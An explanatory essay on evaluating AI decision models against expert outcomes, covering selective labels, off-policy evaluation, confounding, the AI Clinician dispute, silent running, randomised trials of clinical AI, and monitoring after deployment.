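Outcomes can reveal a mistake that a whole profession makes, even if outside reviewers may approve an answer that reflects it. If a drug that most doctors prescribe does nothing, similar patients who go without it will do just as well. But an archive contains outcomes only for the decisions experts made, and often for only some of those.

### Selective labels

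Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases in which the expert made a particular decision. For example, a patient has a test result only if someone tested them, and a defendant can miss a court date only if the judge didn't keep them in jail.

Suppose doctors test 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain and find 20 heart attacks. That 20% rate probably doesn't apply to the other 900, because the doctors had good reasons not to test many of them, such as how well they looked. If a developer scores a model only on the 100 tested patients, the score leaves out any heart attack that the model spotted but the doctors missed.

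One way round the problem is to find experts who treat similar cases differently. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies American judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Which judge hears a case is close to random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. These invented figures show how that helps.

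| Who decides on 1,000 defendants | Released | Released and then committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 78 |
| Lenient judges, after the model jails the 100 it rates riskiest | 800 | 60 |

The last row involves no guesswork, because the lenient judges released all 900 people and the records show how each of them behaved. At the same jailing rate as the strict judges, the model would have prevented 18 more defendants from offending.

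In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The 41.9% figure is harder to trust than the comparison in the table, because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges detained, and nobody knows how all of them would have behaved.

A judge who cares mostly about violent crime could look bad on a measure that counts every offence equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

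### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using what the hospital knew when the patient arrived.

Tested patients had results that could be compared with the model's predictions. On average, testing them cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which American health economists would usually call good value. But the cost was about $1.35 million per year in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and $46,017 in the fifth with the highest. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

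The model's predictions were harder to check for untested patients. Taken at face value, they implied that testing the high-risk untested patients in the held-out data would find 2,738 blockages, when doctors had found only 266 in the patients they tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer judged this implausible. The doctors had information that the model lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A developer who had filled in the missing test results with the model's predictions would have wrongly recorded that doctors missed many heart attacks, when those heart attacks never happened.

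The researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is about 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, but in the small group with the highest predicted risk it was 15.6%.

Among high-risk untested patients who had not even had an ECG, 4.3% suffered an event, which suggests that the doctors had overlooked the risk. If they had recognised it but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

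The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some emergency teams send more patients for testing than others, and the team a patient sees depends on when they arrive. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. For patients with high predicted risk, arriving during one lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

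This comparison assumes that the shift affected survival only through testing. A team that tests more might also be more careful in other ways, but then we would expect low-risk patients to benefit too, and they did not. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients who would have gone untested on any shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both too much and too little testing in national insurance data, but those data did not record shifts.

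Fear of lawsuits, whose effect Frakes and Gruber isolated in military hospitals, could explain the unnecessary tests but not the missed ones. Doctors who test less order fewer unnecessary tests, but they also test fewer of the patients who need it, so a model that copied the doctors who test least would learn to miss more heart attacks.

### Estimating how another policy would have done

Natural experiments like these are rare. Off-policy evaluation is a more general method, which estimates from past records how well a different policy, or way of deciding, would have done. The basic estimate is

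V = (1/n) Σ [p_model(a | x) / p_expert(a | x)] × r

Here x is the recorded case, a is what the expert did, and r is a score for the outcome. The fraction is a weight, so if the model would take an action twice as often as experts do in such cases, each record of that action counts double.

The developer estimates p_expert as the share of experts who took the action in similar cases. For a language model, the developer can estimate p_model by running the same case many times and counting how often the model chooses that action. The probability of one exact wording isn't a suitable estimate, because the same decision can be worded in many ways.

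In this invented example, doctors chose whether to give a drug, and r is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not.

| Patient | What the doctor did | p_expert | p_model | Weight | r | Weight × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Drug | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Drug | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | No drug | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | No drug | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

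The last column adds up to 2.5, so V is 2.5/5, or 0.50. Three of the five patients recovered under the doctors, so the doctors' figure is 0.60. On this evidence the model would do slightly worse, though five patients are too few to support any conclusion.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights (4.5) instead of the number of patients, which gives 0.56. This estimate is somewhat biased in small samples but varies much less from sample to sample.

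### When experts rarely did what the model would do

If doctors withheld the drug in only 2% of cases like patient 4's, while the model withheld it in 90%, the weight would be 0.9/0.02, or 45, and V would be 9.4, on a scale where a perfect policy scores 1. Dividing by the total weight gives a believable 0.96. But if that one patient had not recovered, the same calculation would have given 0.04, because the other four patients hardly affect the result.

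If doctors never withheld the drug in such cases, there would be no records to reweight, and the archive could not show how the model's choice would turn out.

Long series of decisions make this much worse, because the weights for each decision multiply. Suppose a model picks a single treatment at each of 13 decisions, and the doctor has a 70% chance of having picked the same one each time. The whole series will match for only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³), and every other patient will get a weight of zero.

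*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss of usable data in records of intensive care for sepsis. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the model recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

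### When experts acted on something unrecorded

The formula also assumes that x contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, the doctors give the 200 who look ill a drug instead of a scan. The drug raises their chance of survival from 50% to 70%. The other 800 don't need it, and 95% of them survive.

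| Policy | Survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| What the doctors did | 900 |
| Never give the drug, as the formula estimates it | 950 |
| Never give the drug, in reality | 860 |

From the charts, doctors appear to have withheld the drug at random from 80% of similar patients. Weighting each of the 760 untreated survivors by 1/0.8 therefore gives an estimate of 950 survivors if no one were treated. Never treating anyone would actually lead to 40 more deaths, but this estimate makes it appear to save 50 lives.

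If the records had described how the patients looked, the developer would at least discover that every patient who looked ill got the drug, so the archive contains no evidence of what happens to such patients without it.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns the AI Clinician, a system that recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system's choices had a reliably higher value on average than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched its recommendations. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, went further, reporting that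 the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the published results, a policy of never giving either treatment also outscored the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They attributed this to the weights used in scoring. When a very sick patient dies despite treatment that the model would not have given, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the model's score.

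In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the never-treat score covers only the healthiest patients, because the method discards anyone who received a drug. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to fairly common treatments. In 513 of their 750 patient groups, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended.

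That explains the never-treat result, but it also means that the method can score two policies on very different patients, which was the main complaint. The higher doses rule out the crudest version of the bias but not subtler ones. Support of 5% is also low, because an action that doctors take 5% of the time can get a weight of 20 for a single decision, before weights are multiplied across decisions.

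Jeter and colleagues' reconstruction is weaker than their argument about the weights. They built a different model from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed that it left one patient with low blood pressure untreated for hours. As noted in the reply, this is little evidence about the original system.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, also undermined the evidence from matching doses. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a model recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the two agreed. The curve had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so nearly any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to do best when doctors follow it.

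Researchers still use related checks, sometimes with suitable caution. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* relates patients' outcomes to how far their doctors departed from the model's policy, but describes the results as associations, not proof that the policy is best.

A developer can easily test the evaluation itself by using it to score the never-treat policy. If that plainly terrible policy scores well, the new model's good score is very weak evidence that the model is good.

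### When the score measures how ill the patient was

Newer methods avoid weights that grow extremely large. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a second model to predict the long-term result of following a given policy, so it can use patients whose treatment only partly matched that policy. Its estimates can still be misleading if the outcome score mostly reflects how ill patients were to begin with.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, showed this with 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A model that chose blood-thinning treatment appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the outcome score (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for unrecorded influences. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to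 chance. With disability after one year as the outcome, an apparent gain of 0.0133 disappeared.

Subtracting a prediction can also remove some of the real benefit. Rhee puts that loss at up to 27%, which is far too small to explain a fall of about three-quarters. The adjustment shows that the original result did not justify claiming that the model beat the doctors, though it does not prove that the treatments make no difference.

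The timing in evaluation data can also be unrealistic. Many studies of this kind, including the AI Clinician study, group hospital records into fixed four-hour blocks, although real decisions come at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that models trained on such blocks can adapt poorly to irregular timing. Testing them on past records grouped in the same way would not reveal this problem.

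### Outcomes in medicine, law and engineering

Some clinical outcomes are known within days. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. In the main analysis, the model told apart patients who did and did not develop the complication about as well as the specialists. It missed fewer cases, but mainly because it rated more patients as high-risk. A developer who counted only missed cases would have wrongly concluded that the model was better at predicting the complication.

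Other outcomes, such as surviving cancer or avoiding kidney failure, take years to observe. Blood pressure can be measured immediately and is useful for noticing that a model's treatment has left a patient in immediate danger, but it is a poor final measure of whether the treatment works. Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for ignoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still lead to worse survival.

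In law, courts record who won, but that is a weak test of a brief because the facts, the law and the judge influence the result far more. Suppose a better brief raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which would be a large effect for a brief. To detect that reliably, a firm would need about 1,600 comparable cases with the better briefs and 1,600 without. Few firms have that many, and most disputes settle before a court decides them.

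Contracts also have selective labels, because a clause is properly tested only if the parties dispute it. The *pari passu* clause looked harmless for years for this reason. A law firm can learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as a judge rejecting a citation, the other side finding a gap in a draft, or a client calling six months later to ask what a clause means.

Unlike outcomes in law, building collapses are very informative but rare. If one building in 100,000 collapses each year, a firm with 1,000 buildings should expect 0.1 collapses over ten years. Even if a model made collapse ten times as likely, the firm would have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

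Engineers therefore rely on substitutes. A simulation can test a design against a storm that may not come for a century, but if the designer overlooked a wall and the person running the simulation overlooks it too, the simulation won't reveal the mistake. In a load test, engineers put weights on a real floor and measure how far it bends, but this only checks the loads they thought of. Near-miss reports describe cracks, misread drawings and errors that somebody caught in time. These reports depend on people noticing problems and admitting mistakes, so a rise in their number may mean that safety has improved.

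A grossly overbuilt structure passes all of these checks, as well as a strength check. An engineering firm should therefore also track how much material each design uses and compare it with what an independent engineer would need for the same building.

Software is easier to check against outcomes than any of these, because a bad change often crashes a program or slows it down within hours. Security flaws are the exception, since they can have no visible effect until somebody attacks.

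### Running the model silently

Before anyone relies on a model, an organisation can run it on live cases and hide its answers from the people making the decisions. This is called silent running, or shadow mode. It shows whether the model works with late laboratory results, half-finished notes and current patients, which archives represent poorly. When the model and an expert disagree, the organisation can also ask the expert about it the same day, while they still remember what they saw.

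The AI Clinician has gone through this stage. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in two British hospital trusts and compare its recommendations with actual decisions before showing them to clinicians. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty intensive care clinicians reviewed its output at the silent stage. The next study puts the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units.

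Silent running can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the model. If the model recommends a scan but the doctor sends the patient home without one, the label is missing, just as it was in the archive. The organisation can fill in some of the missing labels by calling every patient two weeks later, whether or not they were tested.

The next step is to release the model in stages. A hospital might first show the model's advice to five volunteers, for minor injuries only, with a senior doctor checking each case. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop the release. If it then extends the model to one department at a time, choosing the order by lottery makes the departments still waiting a fair comparison group.

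### Randomised trials

A randomised trial solves this section's central problem because it assigns the model's help at random. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent trial of a language model in everyday care. The trial ran between April and July 2025 in 16 Kenyan clinics staffed by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult.

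Researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have a tool called AI Consult in their record system and 51 to work without it. The tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Researchers called patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians judged whether treatment had failed, without knowing which group each patient was in. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

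| Result | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower for officers without the model. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the model. The direction probably changed because patients were spread unevenly. At one clinic 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the model, and at another only 90 of 675 did. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial rules out a large harm or benefit, but a modest benefit remains possible.

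The notes, by contrast, clearly improved. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes from officers with the model. Judged by the notes alone, the trial would have looked like a success. Care may have improved in ways that two weeks of follow-up could not detect, since most patients with minor illnesses recover anyway. But a model that helps write the notes may improve them more than it improves care.

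The model had no detectable effect on whether feverish patients got antibiotics correctly, but spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

The trial tested officers working with a model, not the model alone, so its results depended partly on how the officers used the advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, physicians rated about 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed it in only 19.5% of those cases, and the physicians judged the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. A newer model might give better advice, but people would still have to act on it.

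The main obstacle to trials like this is the number of patients they need. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients so that they could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 9,000 of them provide about as much information as 6,000 independent patients. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. For deaths and hospital admissions, the researchers cite a figure of over 100,000.

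Trials in law and software have mostly measured how quickly people work and how reviewers grade the result, rather than what later happened to clients or users. A law firm could measure later outcomes by randomly choosing which new contracts its lawyers draft with the model, then counting renegotiations and disputes over the next three years. An engineering firm could do the same with its designs, counting queries from the building site, corrections during construction and tonnes of steel used.

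### What to watch after release

A single accuracy figure is not enough once a model is in use, because people adopt some of its advice and ignore the rest. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the same network of Kenyan clinics in 2024, before the trial. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet reviewers found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. Sixty-seven harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, while in 118 visits the tool completely removed a risk from the clinician's first draft. A hospital should track both the harmful recommendations that reach the final notes and the risks the tool removes, since improving the model and training the staff affect them differently.

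An organization using the model should also track how often experts overrule it, and which experts do. If a doctor who used to disagree with the model once a day stops disagreeing, the model may have improved, or the doctor may have stopped reading its answers. Having staff decide a few cases before they see the model's answer will help distinguish these explanations, and will also show whether staff are losing the skill to work without it.

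Serious harm is so infrequent that monthly counts vary mostly by chance. A hospital that expects three serious events a month will see seven or more in about one month in 30, even if nothing has changed. It should investigate each event as well as count them, and record which version of the model was running, because a supplier can replace the model overnight.

The model will also change the hospital's records. If it advises against testing a certain kind of patient and doctors comply, those patients will have no test results, and later checks of the records won't show whether the advice was right. The hospital can prevent this by following up a random sample of the patients the model advised against testing. It should also mark every decision the model influenced, so that the next developer can tell whether doctors were following the model or using their own judgment.
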